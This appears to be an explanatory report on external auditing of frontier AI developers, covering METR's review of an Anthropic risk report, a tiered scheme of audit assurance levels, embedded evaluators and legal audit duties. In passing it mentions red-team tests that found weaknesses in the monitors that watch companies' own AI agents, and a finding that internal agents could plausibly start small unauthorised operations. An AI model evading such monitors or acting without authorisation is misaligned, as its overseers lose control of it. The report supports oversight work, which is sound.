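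The reviewers rerun 50 of the virology questions with the company's own set-up. The model gets 24 right, compared with 23 in the company's run, so the company evidently ran the test as it described. But this agreement doesn't show that the set-up was good. When the reviewers let the model reason for longer and search the scientific literature, it scores 62% on the full set, which is over the threshold, so the company's score, though accurately reported, doesn't support its claim.

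The volunteer study is also weak. With 20 people in each group, it would usually miss a rise in the success rate from 10% to 30%. The company would have needed about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

The reviewers also interview the staff who ran the tests about things that documents often leave out. They ask when the company set the 60% threshold, what the testers would have tried with another month, and whether anyone disagreed with the conclusion.

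The reviewers may decide that the claim is well supported, that it is wrong, or that it is probably true but the company's evidence doesn't show it. METR reached the third conclusion about a real report in spring 2026.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that argument.

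METR began its official review on 6 March and sent Anthropic the finished text 52 days later, on 27 April. Anthropic gave METR an unpublished supplement containing its internal review of the report, some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR also had material from an earlier review: five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of another report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A small METR team could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

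Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy that they could no longer show where its limits were. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher. METR found several faults in the survey:

- The lowest answer that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box.
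- The survey opened by telling employees that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher danger level in or out, and the key question came under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but it did not follow up in this way with people whose answers implied low risk.
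- Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In fact one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. Based on its own controlled trials, METR doubts that people accurately judge how AI affects programmers' productivity.

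METR also disputed the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but a model that did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction could still speed up AI progress enormously. Anthropic also used AI research as an early indicator for other fields without arguing that AI research would be automated first.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. A government reviewer given the same report before release would not have had the evidence from public use, so it would probably have had to demand more evidence or withhold its agreement.

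The review led to a correction. METR published two versions of its review, one assessing Anthropic's report as it stood and one assuming the changes Anthropic was expected to make, including a clearer account of the employee who hadn't answered. METR (2026) promised to update the review again if Anthropic's revised text differed from those expected changes in ways that affected METR's opinion.

Checking evidence isn't necessarily quicker than testing. Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. METR published reviews of two of its sections on 20 October and 5 November, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. For a check like this to inform a launch, the reviewers would need to see the company's evidence while its staff were still producing it.

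### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit gives in its conclusion. These differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what access testers get. Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Length | What auditors see and do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
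|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Query several versions of the model, read its reasoning, switch filters off, run their own tests, see some internal documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, staff who don't follow the written rules, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Also see logs, safety cases, records of computing use and past incidents; interview staff; rerun a sample of the company's tests | Problems in areas they didn't sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
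| AAL-3, high | Several years | Examine any model, decision or training data, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, tampered monitoring tools or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Use tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

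At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they might report that they had reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its own release rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

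METR's review of the Anthropic report falls between the two. METR used internal documents of the kind auditors would see at AAL-2, but doesn't describe rerunning any of Anthropic's tests for the review.

An American review of up to 30 days is long enough for AAL-1 at most. To reach AAL-2, reviewers would have to start months before the model was ready and have a continuing relationship with the company rather than a new agreement for each launch.

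The higher levels also cover the company as a whole, because some dangers come from how it runs a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure, which Anthropic disclosed in its August report. Its biological filters were off for conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Reviewers who tested the public product during those eleven months would have found the filters on and had no reason to suspect a problem elsewhere. An auditor with access to deployment records might have noticed the problem, although in this case Anthropic reported it voluntarily.

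An audit's conclusion can go out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and filter settings. They want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Governance and other things that change slowly might need checking once or twice a year, while a new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review.

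### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Embedded evaluators work alongside staff and can see tests as they happen, which makes it harder for a company to show only its best results. They also cover the weeks of internal use that a pre-launch review comes too late to catch.

Outside researchers had already tried short versions of this. The METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. On 22 October, after the September commitments, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring in the same way, and had also found new weaknesses. Both exercises tested the companies' defences against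 their own agents, not claims about hacking or biology, and both were much shorter than the multiyear engagement that AAL-3 requires.

Auditors who spend years inside a company may come to share its assumptions or hope to work there. Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it has audited, in either direction, and would bar lead auditors from holding shares in that company. In other industries, auditors often consider their independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor that earned equal fees from five frontier developers and had no other clients would get 20% from each. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues say someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

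Deeper access also makes evaluators a more attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

### Audits required by law

Illinois law will require audits from 2028. Until then, most outside checks depend on the developer's agreement, and the promises are weak. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi) reports that Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking full, public external reviews of its risk reports. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, can request an outside review. It had not requested one for the August report when thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to do so next time.

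A legal duty stops a company from declining an audit, but the auditor still needs something definite to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. Many of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. If a policy says that the company will pause development "as appropriate", an auditor can't show that continuing broke the policy. Similarly, California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation.

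The quality of the auditors matters too. If companies choose and pay their own, they can favour the ones that ask the fewest questions. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. It would be modelled on the American body that oversees financial auditors.

### Errors that the reviewer inherits

Reviewers who rely on the developer's tests inherit its mistakes. If the scaffold was poor, rerunning a sample of the tests with it only reproduces the model's failures. The check may even make matters worse, since officials will trust a low score more once an outsider has confirmed it.

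The best way to check a developer's results is to run a few private tests as well. SecureBio keeps some of its biology tasks private and compares a model's results on these with its results on the tasks SecureBio shares, which can reveal that the model saw the shared tasks in training. Private tests can also expose weak elicitation. If the developer reports 30% on its own test and reviewers get 55% on a private one of similar difficulty, the reviewers should ask how the developer ran its test before accepting the 30%. These spot checks need far fewer tasks than a full review, but they can miss weak elicitation in areas they don't cover.

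Selective disclosure is harder to deal with. Reviewers can compare the company's public and private documents, pick logs at random and interview staff without their managers present. METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), drew on interviews with key employees, internal documents and written answers. Brundage and colleagues think AI auditors, like financial auditors, should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. Even so, a company determined to hide a test result could probably hide it from any audit that is practical today.

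The company's control over publication may be the most serious weakness. Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review of the February report. It didn't use the veto or redact anything, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers would have noticed if no review appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto. It says Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already gave it more editorial independence than before in its risk assessment of February and March 2026. In that assessment, METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but couldn't make them very hard to shut down.

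SecureBio follows the AEF-1 standard, which it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but can't remove unfavourable results. It discloses who paid for the work, which model versions it could access and for how long. If it thinks its access was too limited to judge something, it says so in its public report. This stops readers from mistaking an unchecked area for one where the reviewers found nothing wrong.

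### What only a government can do

Private auditors could do much of this work, and some have more money for it than the American government's testers. METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is roughly seven times CAISI's yearly budget, though the commitments may cover several years.

Classified tests still need a government. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help anyone get past a particular step in making a nuclear weapon. An auditor can confirm that the company ran its test questions properly, but may not be allowed to know whether they covered the right step. A government specialist can know that, and can write a few classified questions to check the claim.

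A government can also make access compulsory and punish false statements, if lawmakers give it those powers. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 would probably need government involvement, both for these powers and for access to national-security information. They envision using AAL-4 for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust an auditor chosen by the other side's companies.

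Auditors inside the company could spend months examining its tests and reruns. Government testers could then use their few weeks with the model on classified questions and on whatever the auditors found doubtful. The government would need to see the full audit, including the parts the company removed from the public version.
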